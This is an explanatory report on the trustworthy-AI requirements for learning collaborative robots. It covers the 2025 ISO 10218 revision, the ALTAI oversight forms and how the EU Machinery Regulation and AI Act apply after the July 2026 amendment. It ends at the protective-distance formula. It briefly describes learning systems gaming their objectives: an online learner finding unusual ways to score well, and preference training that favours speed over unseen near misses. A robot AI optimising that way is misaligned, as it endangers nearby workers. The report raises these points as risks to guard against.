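# Trustworthy AI requirements for adaptive collaborative robots: oversight, robustness, transparency and accountability

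## Adaptive collaborative robots and the requirements for trustworthy AI

An industrial robot is a programmable arm, or another machine with several driven joints, that moves tools and parts in a factory. The traditional kind repeats a fixed program behind a fence, which keeps people safe by keeping them away from the moving arm. A collaborative robot works in a space that people also use, so it needs other protections, such as sensors that slow the arm when a person comes near or limits on how hard it can push. An adaptive collaborative robot also changes its behaviour based on data, during use or through updates.

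*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (High-Level Expert Group on AI, 2020) uses the policy term "trustworthy AI" for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and breaks it down into requirements such as human oversight and accountability. Most frameworks of this kind were developed around software. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that they miss much of what matters when AI controls a body, because physical actions can cause irreversible harm.

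### Collaboration belongs to the application

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, no longer treats the "cobot" as a type of machine. Packaging News quotes the new wording of Part 2: "Only the application can be developed, verified, and validated as a collaborative application." Rosanne Jessop, who runs the safety firm Pilz in Australia and New Zealand, explained to the magazine that a robot is the same whether a factory puts it in a fenced cell or an open space. Manufacturing Dive reported that the American standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06, made the same change.

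The two parts of ISO 10218 follow this split. Part 1 mainly addresses the manufacturer and covers the robot alone, which ISO (2025) treats as partly completed machinery. Part 2 covers the robot once someone, usually a specialist firm called an integrator, has built it into a work cell for a specific job. According to the automation supplier IDEC, the application then includes the robot system (the arm, its gripper or other tool, and the tool's sensors), the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery. Servo Dynamics' *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit* mentions light curtains, safety scanners and the robot's own safety functions as alternatives to a safety fence.

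Whether a robot arm is safe depends largely on what it holds and where it works. An arm that hands over foam blocks may be harmless at a speed at which the same arm, holding a sharp-edged metal bracket, would cut somebody's hand. If the arm is next to a wall, a person it pushes has no room to move away. "Collaborative robot" is still useful shorthand for a robot in a collaborative application.

One such application will serve as the example from here on. An arm at an assembly station picks a part from a tray, carries it across a shared bench and holds it out to a worker, who takes it and fits it. Workers differ in height, in whether they sit, and in where they like to receive the part. After every handover, the controller adjusts the stored position and pace for that worker to improve comfort and output. A camera above the bench feeds a person detector, a neural network that the supplier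 trained beforehand, and the arm slows when the detector registers somebody close by. Unlike the handover settings, the detector does not change in use, but it performs a safety function, meaning one intended to prevent or reduce harm.

### What adapts, and when

The smallest adaptation is the tuning of force and stiffness. Many controllers make an arm behave like a spring and damper around its target:

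F = K(x_target − x) + D(v_target − v)

Here F is the force the arm exerts, x its position, v its velocity, K the stiffness and D the damping. With K at 1,000 newtons per metre, a worker who holds the gripper 5 centimetres from a stationary target feels 50 newtons. With K at 200 newtons per metre, the worker feels 10 newtons. Software that lowers K when somebody pulls on the part changes how hard the arm pushes back without changing its planned path.

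Personal handover settings are a few stored numbers per worker. A simple rule would be:

p_new = p_old + α(h − p_old)

where p is the stored handover position, h the point at which the worker actually took the part, and α a learning rate. With α at 0.2, ten handovers at a new spot close about 89% of the gap. An engineer can read such numbers, cap them and reset them. They can still drift the wrong way. Suppose the arm comes uncomfortably close and the worker leans back before taking the part. The rule records the retreat as a preference, and the next part arrives closer still.

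Learning from demonstration replaces a programmed path with one that software infers from examples. A worker guides the arm by hand, or steers it remotely, while the system records sensor readings and movements. A training procedure then uses the recordings to fit a policy, a function that maps sensor readings to the next movement. Such policies tend to perform worse the further the arm is from the demonstrated examples, since each small deviation takes it into a situation that no demonstrator covered.

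People can also rate movements instead of demonstrating them. Workers watch two handovers, A and B, and pick the better one. Software fits a score r to many such choices, typically so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

and then trains the policy to earn a high score. Whatever the raters did not notice has no weight. If they like quick handovers and never see a near miss, training will favour speed.

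In a fleet update, the manufacturer pools data from many robots, trains a new version centrally and sends it to every customer. An arm in one plant can therefore behave differently after an update because of something that happened in another company's building. Apptronik, an American maker of humanoid robots, has opened a 90,000-square-foot "Robot Park" in Austin, where its Apollo 2 robots gather real-world data for training with Google DeepMind (Abdullahi, 2026, *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’*).

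General-purpose robot models are the most adaptive. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a plain-language instruction and generates movements, for many tasks and different types of robot. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026, can adapt to a new robot in a few hours, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. With such a model, a new instruction from the operator can be enough to produce a new movement.

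| Kind of adaptation | What changes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Force and stiffness tuning | A few control settings | During a movement or between tasks |
| Personal handover settings | Stored position and pace for each worker | After each handover |
| Learning from demonstration | The policy for a task | Usually in a teaching session |
| Learning from human ratings | The score and the policy | Usually in rounds of training |
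| Fleet update | The model on every robot | At each release |
| General-purpose model | Potentially the task itself | At retraining, or with a new instruction |

Engineers also distinguish frozen models from models that learn online. A frozen model's internal parameters stay fixed after training. Its behaviour can still vary with new inputs, such as different lighting or a new instruction, but someone can test that exact version, store it, and reload it after an accident. A system that learns online keeps changing its parameters as it works, so by the end of its first shift it may differ from the version that passed the tests. The expert group's glossary identifies another hazard of online learning, catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new information damages what the model had already learned.

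The line between the two is less clear than the definitions suggest. In the handover example, every neural network could be frozen while the stored positions change daily. A fleet of frozen models that gets a new version each month also adapts, but in steps. It is disputed whether frozen models fall under "self-evolving behaviour", the term used in the EU's Machinery Regulation.

### Learning robots in factories

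The International Federation of Robotics reported in its *Press Releases* (2026) that a record five million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, up 9% in a year, with more than 600,000 new installations. These headline figures do not separate collaborative robots from fenced ones, or show how many robots can learn. The federation expects robots to become more autonomous. The first item on its list of trends for 2026, as summarised in ProcessOnline's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026* (2026), is robots that use AI to work independently, but this is a trade body's forecast and includes no count of such robots.

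The best-documented recent case is a Mercedes-Benz pilot in which Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids ran Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 model on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Google DeepMind announced the model on 10 November 2026 (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands to pick loose metal brackets and place them in designated containers, while another model handled the workflow. The robots succeeded 96% of the time.

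A 96% success rate is impressive for a dexterous task on a real line, but the project is a proof of concept. The journalist 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, notes that the companies have not disclosed the number of trials, the duration of the task or the pace of the line. If the 96% refers to single picks, a robot that makes one pick a minute would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. More importantly, the rate measures only whether tasks were finished, and a robot can finish a task after brushing somebody's arm. Neither account describes people working within the robot's reach. The adaptation also took place beforehand. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, described a few weeks of extra training and then only a small drop in performance on the real line, and neither account suggests that the robots learned during the shift.

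Other carmakers are at an earlier stage. Guyot (2026) reports in *Après BMW et Mercedes, Volvo fait entrer des robots humanoïdes* that Volvo has begun to train Hexagon's AEON robots for its plant in Ghent and wants them in production by mid-2027. In April, Siemens (2026) announced a factory deployment of the HMND 01 robot, made by the company Humanoid, and called the deployment a landmark. Learned control has therefore reached factory floors, though much of the public evidence consists of pilots and company announcements, and it is mostly about humanoids. Ordinary arms that adjust a handover position get little press coverage, and it is hard to tell how many are in use.

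### From seven requirements to four

The European Commission set up its expert group in June 2018. The group's Ethics Guidelines followed in April 2019 and named seven requirements:

1. human oversight, together with respect for people's own agency
2. robustness, which includes safety and resistance to attack
3. privacy and the sound handling of data
4. transparency about how a system reaches its decisions and where its limits lie
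5. fairness, which covers accessibility and the avoidance of bias
6. the well-being of society and the environment
7. accountability, including audits and redress for people who suffer harm

After a pilot phase that included fifty in-depth interviews with companies, the group turned the seven requirements into ALTAI, a questionnaire it published in July 2020. Firms complete it themselves, and the group's members do not guarantee that a system assessed this way meets the requirements. The binding rules came later and are worded differently.

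The questionnaire is general, but it suits a robot cell rather well. The group asks about a stop button or a procedure to abort an operation safely, about whether a firm can trace a decision back to the model or rules behind it, and about whether the employer informed and consulted workers in advance. It also asks whether the system uses online continual learning and, if so, whether its developers considered that it might learn "novel or unusual methods to score well on its objective function". Another question is whether the firm has a mechanism to evaluate when a changed system merits a new review of its robustness and safety. That is the right question for a firm that runs the handover arm, but the questionnaire sets no threshold for such a change, so the firm has to decide for itself when a review is due.

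The group distinguishes three forms of human oversight. Human in the loop means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle. Taken literally, this cannot work for the handover arm, because its controller may issue hundreds of commands a second, and the group concedes that such intervention is often neither possible nor desirable. In a looser version, the worker would press a pedal before each approach. Human on the loop means that people can intervene while the system is being designed and monitor it in operation. For example, an engineer might review the learned positions every week, or a line leader might watch the arm and be able to stop it. Human in command means that people can decide whether, when and how to use the system. Here the employer has that power and can restrict the arm to certain parts, turn learning off or return the machine.

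*Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) adds a fourth arrangement, human out of the loop, and gives the example of fully automated sections of vehicle assembly lines, which are more or less the old fenced cell. The expert group also has a rule of thumb that, other things being equal, the less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. An arm that moves faster than people can react therefore depends heavily on testing.

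Four of the seven requirements bear most directly on whether such an arm injures somebody and what happens afterwards. Robustness affects how likely the arm is to cause an injury, oversight and transparency determine whether people nearby can anticipate its movements and stop it, and accountability determines who is responsible if it injures someone. The remaining requirements still matter in a robot cell. For example, a handover profile is personal data about how an individual moves, and a detector that misses a worker in a wheelchair is both unfair and dangerous. This report discusses these requirements where they affect one of the four.

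Yang and colleagues instead sort the elements of AI governance by how each changes when the system is embodied. Dataset security and software auditability carry over unchanged. Explainability, traceability, oversight and continuous learning need rethinking, because a robot's decisions depend on what its sensors register at that instant and liability extends to bodily harm. Physical safety and hardware auditing have no digital precedent. Yang and colleagues also place privacy and fairness in the group that needs rethinking, so the case for singling out four requirements rests on the risk of injury, not on how much of each is new.

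Two frameworks from outside the EU institutions cover similar ground. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, lists characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, resilience, transparency and accountability. It divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It treats human oversight as a process to define and document, not as a separate characteristic. ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is a management-system standard under which an outside auditor can certify that a company has policies, roles and reviews for its AI. Certification is useful to buyers, but a certified company could still sell a robot arm that stops too late.

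### Approval assumes behaviour known in advance

Before a collaborative application goes into service, the integrator works out what the robot will do and where people will be, looks for hazards, and chooses and tests protective measures. The tests measure how far the arm travels before it stops and how hard it presses. The results hold for the speeds, loads and positions tested.

A collaborative robot that learns can become more hazardous without malfunctioning. A fast worker may train the arm to move at 0.7 metres per second instead of 0.5, which nearly doubles its kinetic energy and lengthens its stopping distance. With another worker, the handover point may gradually rise from chest height to the face, where the same contact would do more damage. This complicates validation, because under the 2025 wording of ISO 10218 only the application can be validated as collaborative. The application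 includes the task program, and learning can alter what that program does.

Yang and colleagues date robots that react to vision, force and touch to the 1970s, and industry found ways to make those robots safe. They followed fixed if-then rules, so an assessor could read the rules and expect the same reaction to the same input a year later. Learned behaviour is much harder to interpret, and a system that learns online may react differently to the same input within a week. Kowald and colleagues list the dynamics of evolving systems among the open research challenges for trustworthy AI as a whole.

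Approving limits instead of behaviour is more promising. The integrator sets a top speed and a region that the gripper may not leave, validates the worst case within those limits, and lets the arm learn inside them. This looks workable for the handover settings because position and pace are numbers that separate software can check.

It does not carry over easily to the person detector, because there is no simple numerical bound on noticing people. When the detector fails, the speed limit that depends on it fails too. Yang and colleagues describe such a failure in a San Francisco robotaxi. The perception software misclassified the situation, the planner pulled over when it should have stayed put, and the car dragged a pedestrian. In the handover cell, the detector might miss a worker who crouches to pick up a screw, and even a working speed control would then act on false information. Google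 DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* reports that the company's Gemini Robotics 1.5 models can detect people who enter the robot's operating area and are designed to stop work when that happens, but it calls the feature ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

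## Which European rules apply, and from when

Two EU product laws cover a robot that learns. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines and replaces a directive from 2006. The AI Act (Council of the European Union, 2024) applies to AI in any field and places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. Both laws were originally going to apply in full to a robot with a learned safety function. The EU changed this in July 2026, and most of the AI Act's requirements will now apply to such a robot indirectly, through additions that the European Commission must make to the Machinery Regulation.

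| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment that takes machinery out of most of the AI Act |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's duties for software that rates or manages workers |
| 2 August 2028 | At the latest, the new AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

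Most duties under the Machinery Regulation fall on the manufacturer. For a robot cell, the manufacturer is normally the integrator, because a bare arm is only partly completed machinery and the finished cell is the machine. An employer that builds a cell for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

The old directive, which has no category for machine learning, applies until 20 January 2027. Machines that reached the market under the directive by then may stay on sale. But a cell that an integrator finishes in March 2027 is a new machine and has to meet the new Regulation, even if the customer bought the arm in 2026.

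### How a learned function becomes high-risk

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself. The product must also need a conformity assessment by an outside body.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. The provider, meaning the firm that develops the AI system or sells it under its own name, determines the intended purpose.

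A firm cannot take an AI function out of the high-risk class by calling it a comfort feature if a fault in it could hurt somebody. The new Article 6(1a) excludes AI that serves solely non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b), also new, overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

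Neither paragraph settles whether to assume the robot's other protections are working when judging that fault. If assessors ignored all other protections, nearly any software that moves a heavy arm would be a safety component, and Article 6(1a) would exclude very little in a robot cell. Considering protections that are independent of the learned software makes more sense, but a cautious lawyer could read the text the other way.

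For the second condition, the Machinery Regulation sorts machines into three groups. Manufacturers of products in Part A of its Annex I must use a notified body. Manufacturers of products in Part B may assess them themselves, but only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Manufacturers of all other machines, including ordinary robot cells, assess their own products.

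Part A has two entries for machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Item 5 covers safety components sold separately. Item 6 covers machines with such a system built in, but "in respect only of those systems". According to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), a notified body assesses only the embedded system under item 6. In the handover cell, the notified body would examine a self-evolving detector, and the integrator would remain responsible for assessing the rest of the cell, including the gripper and the bench.

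The manufacturer can choose among three procedures. In the first, the notified body examines one specimen and the manufacturer builds the others to match. In the second, the notified body approves the manufacturer's whole quality system. In the third, it checks a single unit, which seems best suited to a cell that an integrator builds once for one customer.

### What changed in July 2026

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A, alongside those laws. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk systems in products covered by Section B: the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new article on real-world testing, and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws and set transitional rules. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

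A learned safety function in a robot can thus still be high-risk, but the label now has few direct consequences. Instead, the Commission must adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary law that the European Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which contains the essential health and safety requirements, and must reflect the following parts of the AI Act:

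- Chapter III, Section 2, which covers risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy together with robustness and cybersecurity
- Article 17, on quality management
- Article 19, on keeping automatic logs
- Article 72, on monitoring after sale
- Article 73, on reporting serious incidents

The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028. The Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend that period by another two, so the Commission would be wise to finish them by the start of April 2028.

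The new testing rule may interest robot makers sooner. Under Article 60a, a member state may let firms test high-risk AI in real conditions before certification if they agree on a plan with the authorities. It could, for example, allow a trial of a learned detector on a working assembly line.

The shortened list of provisions applies only to AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1). Non-high-risk AI in a machine remains subject to the Act's general provisions, such as firms' duty to support their staff's AI literacy. Read literally, the rules apply that duty to software that learns a comfortable handover pace but not to a high-risk detector that keeps the robot's arm away from people. This was probably unintended.

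### What the transfer list leaves out

Some of the omissions hardly matter because the Machinery Regulation has similar rules. Manufacturers must keep technical documentation for ten years, correct or recall machines that break the rules, and warn the authorities about dangerous ones. Importers and distributors also have duties.

The largest omission is Article 26 of the AI Act, which sets the duties of "deployers", in this case employers. It requires them to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs, and inform workers and their representatives before using it. The Machinery Regulation covers the firms that make, modify and sell machines. Its Article 5 allows member states to set rules that protect workers while machines are in use, but does not set any itself.

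Workplace safety law fills much of this gap. The EU's framework directive on safety at work, 89/391/EEC, requires employers to assess risks, inform and train workers, and consult them about new technology. Directive 2009/104/EC, on work equipment, requires employers to provide suitable equipment, have it inspected before first use if its safety depends on how it is installed, and arrange special inspections after events such as modifications or accidents. These duties already apply to the handover cell, whether or not its software counts as high-risk, and national law may go further.

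The directives predate the problem, though, and contain no provisions specific to AI. Neither explicitly requires an employer to keep a detector's logs or to report a suspicious pattern of missed detections to the supplier. An employer would probably do both after a good risk assessment, but might not after a mediocre one.

Article 43(4) of the AI Act, which concerns systems that continue to learn after sale, is also missing from the list. If the provider determined certain changes in advance and documented them at the first assessment, those changes do not count as a substantial modification and do not require a new assessment. Few products seem to need this rule more than adaptive robots. The Machinery Regulation has a partial substitute, since its definition of substantial modification covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, but it does not tie planned changes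 to the assessed documentation in the same way.

Another omission affects integrators who buy their AI from suppliers. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires suppliers of models and components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and technical access they will give the provider. Without this requirement, an integrator that wants to know how a vision company trained its person detector has to negotiate for that information. The penalties that member states set under the Machinery Regulation also replace the AI Act's fines, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches of these duties.

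### Is a frozen model "self-evolving"?

The Machinery Regulation repeatedly uses the term "self-evolving" but never defines it. There is little doubt that the term covers a model that keeps learning in use, but there is dispute over whether it also covers frozen models, such as the person detector in the handover cell.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that frozen models count because they acquired their behaviour by adapting to data. In its view, the risk comes from machine learning itself as well as from learning after sale. Intertek would gain work from a broad reading, but its point about risk is fair, because a frozen network can fail on a crouching worker just as badly as one that keeps learning after sale.

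The wording favours the narrow reading. If every trained model were self-evolving, the term would add nothing to "using machine learning approaches", which appears beside it in both entries of Part A. The general principles in Annex III also require manufacturers to assess hazards that might arise during the machine's lifecycle from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and a frozen detector's behaviour has no such evolution.

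The purpose of Part A favours the broad reading. Under Article 6(7) of the Machinery Regulation, a category with a serious inherent risk belongs in Part A if, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or methods of risk assessment are uncertain. Both are true of a neural network that detects people, whether or not it is frozen. But this argument concerns what lawmakers ought to list, so it is weaker evidence of what they did list. A detector that the supplier retrains every month on data from its whole fleet falls between the two readings, and "partially self-evolving" might well cover it.

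How much the answer matters depends on how the detector is sold. If a vision company sells it separately, the company needs a notified body on either reading. Protective devices that detect people are in Part B, so even on the narrow reading the company may assess its own product only if harmonised standards cover everything relevant, and for learned detection they currently do not. Officials said at the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025) that a missing standard creates no exemption from outside assessment, and the draft minutes of a later meeting (European Commission, 2026) record the same position.

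If the integrator trains the detector, freezes it and builds it into the cell, the Part B entry does not seem to apply, because the Machinery Regulation reserves the term "safety component" for parts that a firm places on the market independently. On the broad reading, item 6 of Part A applies and a notified body must examine the detector. On the narrow reading, the integrator assesses its own work. The detector then also fails the AI Act's second condition, so it is not high-risk and the requirements due in 2028 will not apply to it.

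The Commission's guide to the Regulation could help, although it will not be binding. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2025) assigned AI safety functions to a 41-member subgroup and asked for draft texts by 12 January 2026. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's machinery experts endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, on topics such as cybersecurity and vibration, but that the editorial group had not yet fully approved the text on AI safety functions. An integrator with a frozen detector may have to decide how to interpret the Regulation before that text is settled, and the cautious choice is to go to a notified body.

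### Three functions of the handover cell

The software that learns each worker's handover pace is meant to improve comfort and output, so Article 6(1a) appears to exclude it. That exclusion depends on the rest of the cell. A wrongly learned pace only makes the handover awkward if the arm is kept safe by a fixed speed limit that learning cannot alter. But if the learned pace is the only thing that slows the arm near a person's face, its failure endangers that person, and Article 6(1b) makes the software a safety component.

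Even then, the pace software would probably not be high-risk, because Part A covers learning systems that ensure safety functions, and slowing down for comfort is not a safety function. The software could become high-risk only if a notified body's examination of the detector counted as an assessment of the whole machine, and the notified bodies' guidance suggests that it does not. The software still has to meet the general machinery requirements, including the rule that a self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space.

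The person detector is a safety component on any reading of the rules, because it is meant to slow the arm when someone is near. Whether it is high-risk and whether it needs a notified body depend on the points above. Somewhat oddly, the detector may need outside assessment even though it never changes, while the pace software, which evolves in use, probably will not.

If the employer adds software that learns from the handover records and scores each worker, that software has nothing to do with machine safety, and the July change leaves it fully within the AI Act. Annex III of the AI Act lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour, or that allocates tasks based on individual behaviour or traits. A provider can sometimes claim an exemption for a system that poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people, and it is hard to argue that scoring individual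 workers is not profiling.

The duties for this software begin on 2 December 2027, and here employers do have the obligations in Article 26. A vendor that lawfully puts a product on the market before that date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design.

Whether software counts as pace software or rating software depends on how it is used. A stored pace of 0.5 metres per second is a comfort setting if it only sets the arm's speed. If a manager feeds the same number into a model that predicts who deserves a bonus, that model falls under Annex III.

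Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A robot that uses a camera to detect signs of annoyance and adjusts its arm to keep the worker content would fall under the ban. The employer could invoke the safety exception by arguing that annoyed workers have more accidents, but this looks weak if the software mainly serves to keep the line moving. Where an exception does apply, emotion recognition is still listed as high-risk in Annex III.

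The Act's recitals class happiness, sadness and anger as emotions, but pain and fatigue as physical states, and they mention systems that detect tiredness in pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. Software that slows a robot's arm when it detects drooping eyelids is therefore outside the ban on inferring emotions. Detecting an obvious expression or gesture, such as a smile or a raised hand, is also outside the ban unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. The recitals don't say whether stress is an emotion or a physical state, so an employer that wants to measure it is likely to face a dispute over whether the ban applies.

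### The trade unions' objection

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, set out the objection of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the AI itself was at fault. They argue that the AI Act had binding rules for such systems and that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent. Workers must now wait for replacement rules that might be weaker. Standards can help in the meantime, but they cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

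In the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, lawmakers justify the change by stating that applying both laws to the same machine might cause duplication, and they promise protection consistent with the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on its June vote, says the aim is to help companies comply while keeping the Act's main provisions. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, explains that, in principle, manufacturers will not have to assess the AI component and the machine separately. EUROGIP accepts that lawmakers meant to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but adds that the result depends on the content of the delegated acts.

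The complaint about delay is the weakest part of the unions' case. The AI Act's high-risk duties for products were not due to apply until August 2027, and the same amendment postponed them to 2 August 2028 for all products under Annex I. If the Commission meets its deadline, AI requirements will apply to robots no later than to medical devices. Ståhl and Romani also overstate the gap in the Machinery Regulation, which has its own rules on self-evolving machines and on protecting software against corruption. They are right that it lacks comparable rules on training data, bias and quality management.

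Their claim that the AI Act could already prevent duplication is better supported. One of the Omnibus's own recitals says that the Act complements product laws "without duplicating them" and names three articles that let firms merge the paperwork. For products that stay in Section A, lawmakers chose a milder remedy, which lets the Commission switch off individual AI Act duties where a product law protects people equally well. The recitals don't make it obvious why machinery needed the stronger remedy, and mention only the "specific nature" of the sector.

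Both sides should also worry about how well some obligations will fit into the Machinery Regulation. Annex III sets requirements for the design and construction of machines, but companies carry out quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting for years after building a machine. The Commission has to express these duties as health and safety requirements for a product, and parts of them could easily be lost.

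IBF Solutions reports that four industry associations, representing makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden equipment and materials-handling equipment, asked the EU to postpone items 5 and 6 of Part A. In reply to a joint industry paper, ETUC argued that notified bodies do not need harmonised standards to gain accreditation for machines with AI, because accreditors can review the bodies' procedures against the state of the art, check the competence of their staff and watch demonstrations on test models. The July amendment did not change either item or the January 2027 date.

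### Standards are late

A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the law. In January 2025 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards under the Machinery Regulation, including for AI-powered safety features, with the most urgent due by 20 January 2026. At the Commission's expert meeting in April 2025, the standards bodies' representative knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, and suggested that few machines yet used AI for safety.

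According to *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, published by the construction equipment makers' association CECE, the Commission intends to carry over the vast majority of standards from the old directive and is checking for gaps where requirements are new, including those for AI-based safety functions. The British trade body CEA says the Commission may list a standard with restrictions where it finds such a gap. For a robot cell, that could mean a presumption of conformity for the stopping distance and the emergency stop but not for the learned detector.

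Copyright has caused further delay. After a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in March 2024 on public access to standards, CEN and CENELEC stopped offering standards for official listing. They resumed with purely European standards that October, but in April 2025 the problem remained for those shared with the international bodies ISO and IEC, including ISO 10218.

As a stopgap, high-risk AI in machinery that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards will also benefit from the presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation. But those standards are also behind schedule, one reason lawmakers gave for postponing the high-risk duties. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime, and to consider the state of science and technology too if they want to limit their liability.

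### Outside the EU

No American agency approves industrial robots before sale. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no standard specific to robots and relies on general machine-guarding rules and the employer's duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. According to a Northern Ireland Assembly document, the EU Machinery Regulation applies in Northern Ireland, as does the one article of the July amendment that changes it. Great Britain still uses regulations from 2008 that implemented the old EU directive. Japan requires a fence or similar protection around industrial robots, but since 2013 its labour ministry has accepted robot cells without one if a risk assessment shows that contact is not dangerous. South Korea's general AI law took effect in January 2026, with extra duties for "high-impact" uses in fields such as health care and hiring.

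## Keeping learned movements within safe limits

The European Union's Machinery Regulation lets a machine learn but limits what learning may change. Section 1.2.1 of Annex III requires the manufacturer to establish the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then alter settings or rules in a way that could create a hazardous situation, including during the learning phase. The control system of a machine with self-evolving behaviour must not cause actions beyond the "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

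The ban on hazardous changes applies to every machine under the Regulation, so it covers a machine with a frozen model whether or not that model counts as self-evolving. The rule on the task and movement space applies only to self-evolving machines. The handover arm, whose settings change in use, falls under both.

A learned change is acceptable if the risk assessment already covered it. For example, a robot arm may move its handover point 10 centimetres to the left within the region that the integrator assessed, but it may not raise the top speed that the integrator used to calculate the stopping distance. The simplest way to comply is to store safety limits separately from learned preferences, in memory that the learning software cannot write to. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO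 10218 and finds that Part 2 now requires protection of safety settings against unauthorised changes. It also requires checksums, which are short codes calculated from the settings and used to detect changes to them.

The Regulation does not define "task and movement space". A movement space is fairly easy to specify as a region and a set of top speeds, but a task is harder to specify. An arm can stay within those limits and still hold out a metal bracket with the sharp edge towards the worker. The handover software cannot cause this, because it adjusts only position and pace. A general-purpose model that acts on new instructions could, and a check on position and speed would not detect it.

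### Four ways to share a space

The 2016 technical specification ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices*, sets out four ways for robots to share a workspace with people, and learning could undermine each of them.

| Way of working | What protects the person | A learned change that could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-rated monitored stop | The arm stands still while somebody is in the shared space | An earlier restart to save time |
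| Hand guiding | The arm moves only as the person guides it | Lower stiffness, which lets the arm swing further |
| Speed and separation monitoring | The arm slows or stops to keep a protective distance | Higher speed, which lengthens the stop |
| Power and force limiting | Contact stays below limits of force and pressure | A handover point closer to the face |

The handover cell needs a combination of safety methods. Speed and separation monitoring suits the arm's movement across the bench, but the worker eventually has to take hold of the part, so for the last stretch the arm must either stop and wait or move under power and force limiting.

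The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 named the four methods but gave few details, so integrators used the technical specification alongside it. The 2025 edition of Part 2 absorbs the specification. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the formula for the protective distance is now in a normative annex, so a firm that claims to follow the standard has to apply it. The force and pressure limits for 29 body regions are in an informative annex, as is the method for measuring contact. The main text still requires integrators to measure forces and pressures, and to assess contact with the face and head specifically. The instruction handbook must state stopping distances for separation monitoring, and effective masses and contact areas for force limiting. If the arm learns to move faster than the integrator assumed, those figures become wrong.

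IBF Solutions counts three types of collaboration in the new 2025 edition, leaving out the monitored stop, while Hartmann and colleagues still count four. The difference hardly matters in practice, because integrators can still use "monitored standstill", which the new edition defines as a separate safety function.

### How much distance the arm needs

*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula for the protective distance from ISO/TS 15066:

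S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops. S_r is how far the arm travels before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it travels while braking. C is how far a hand can get into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

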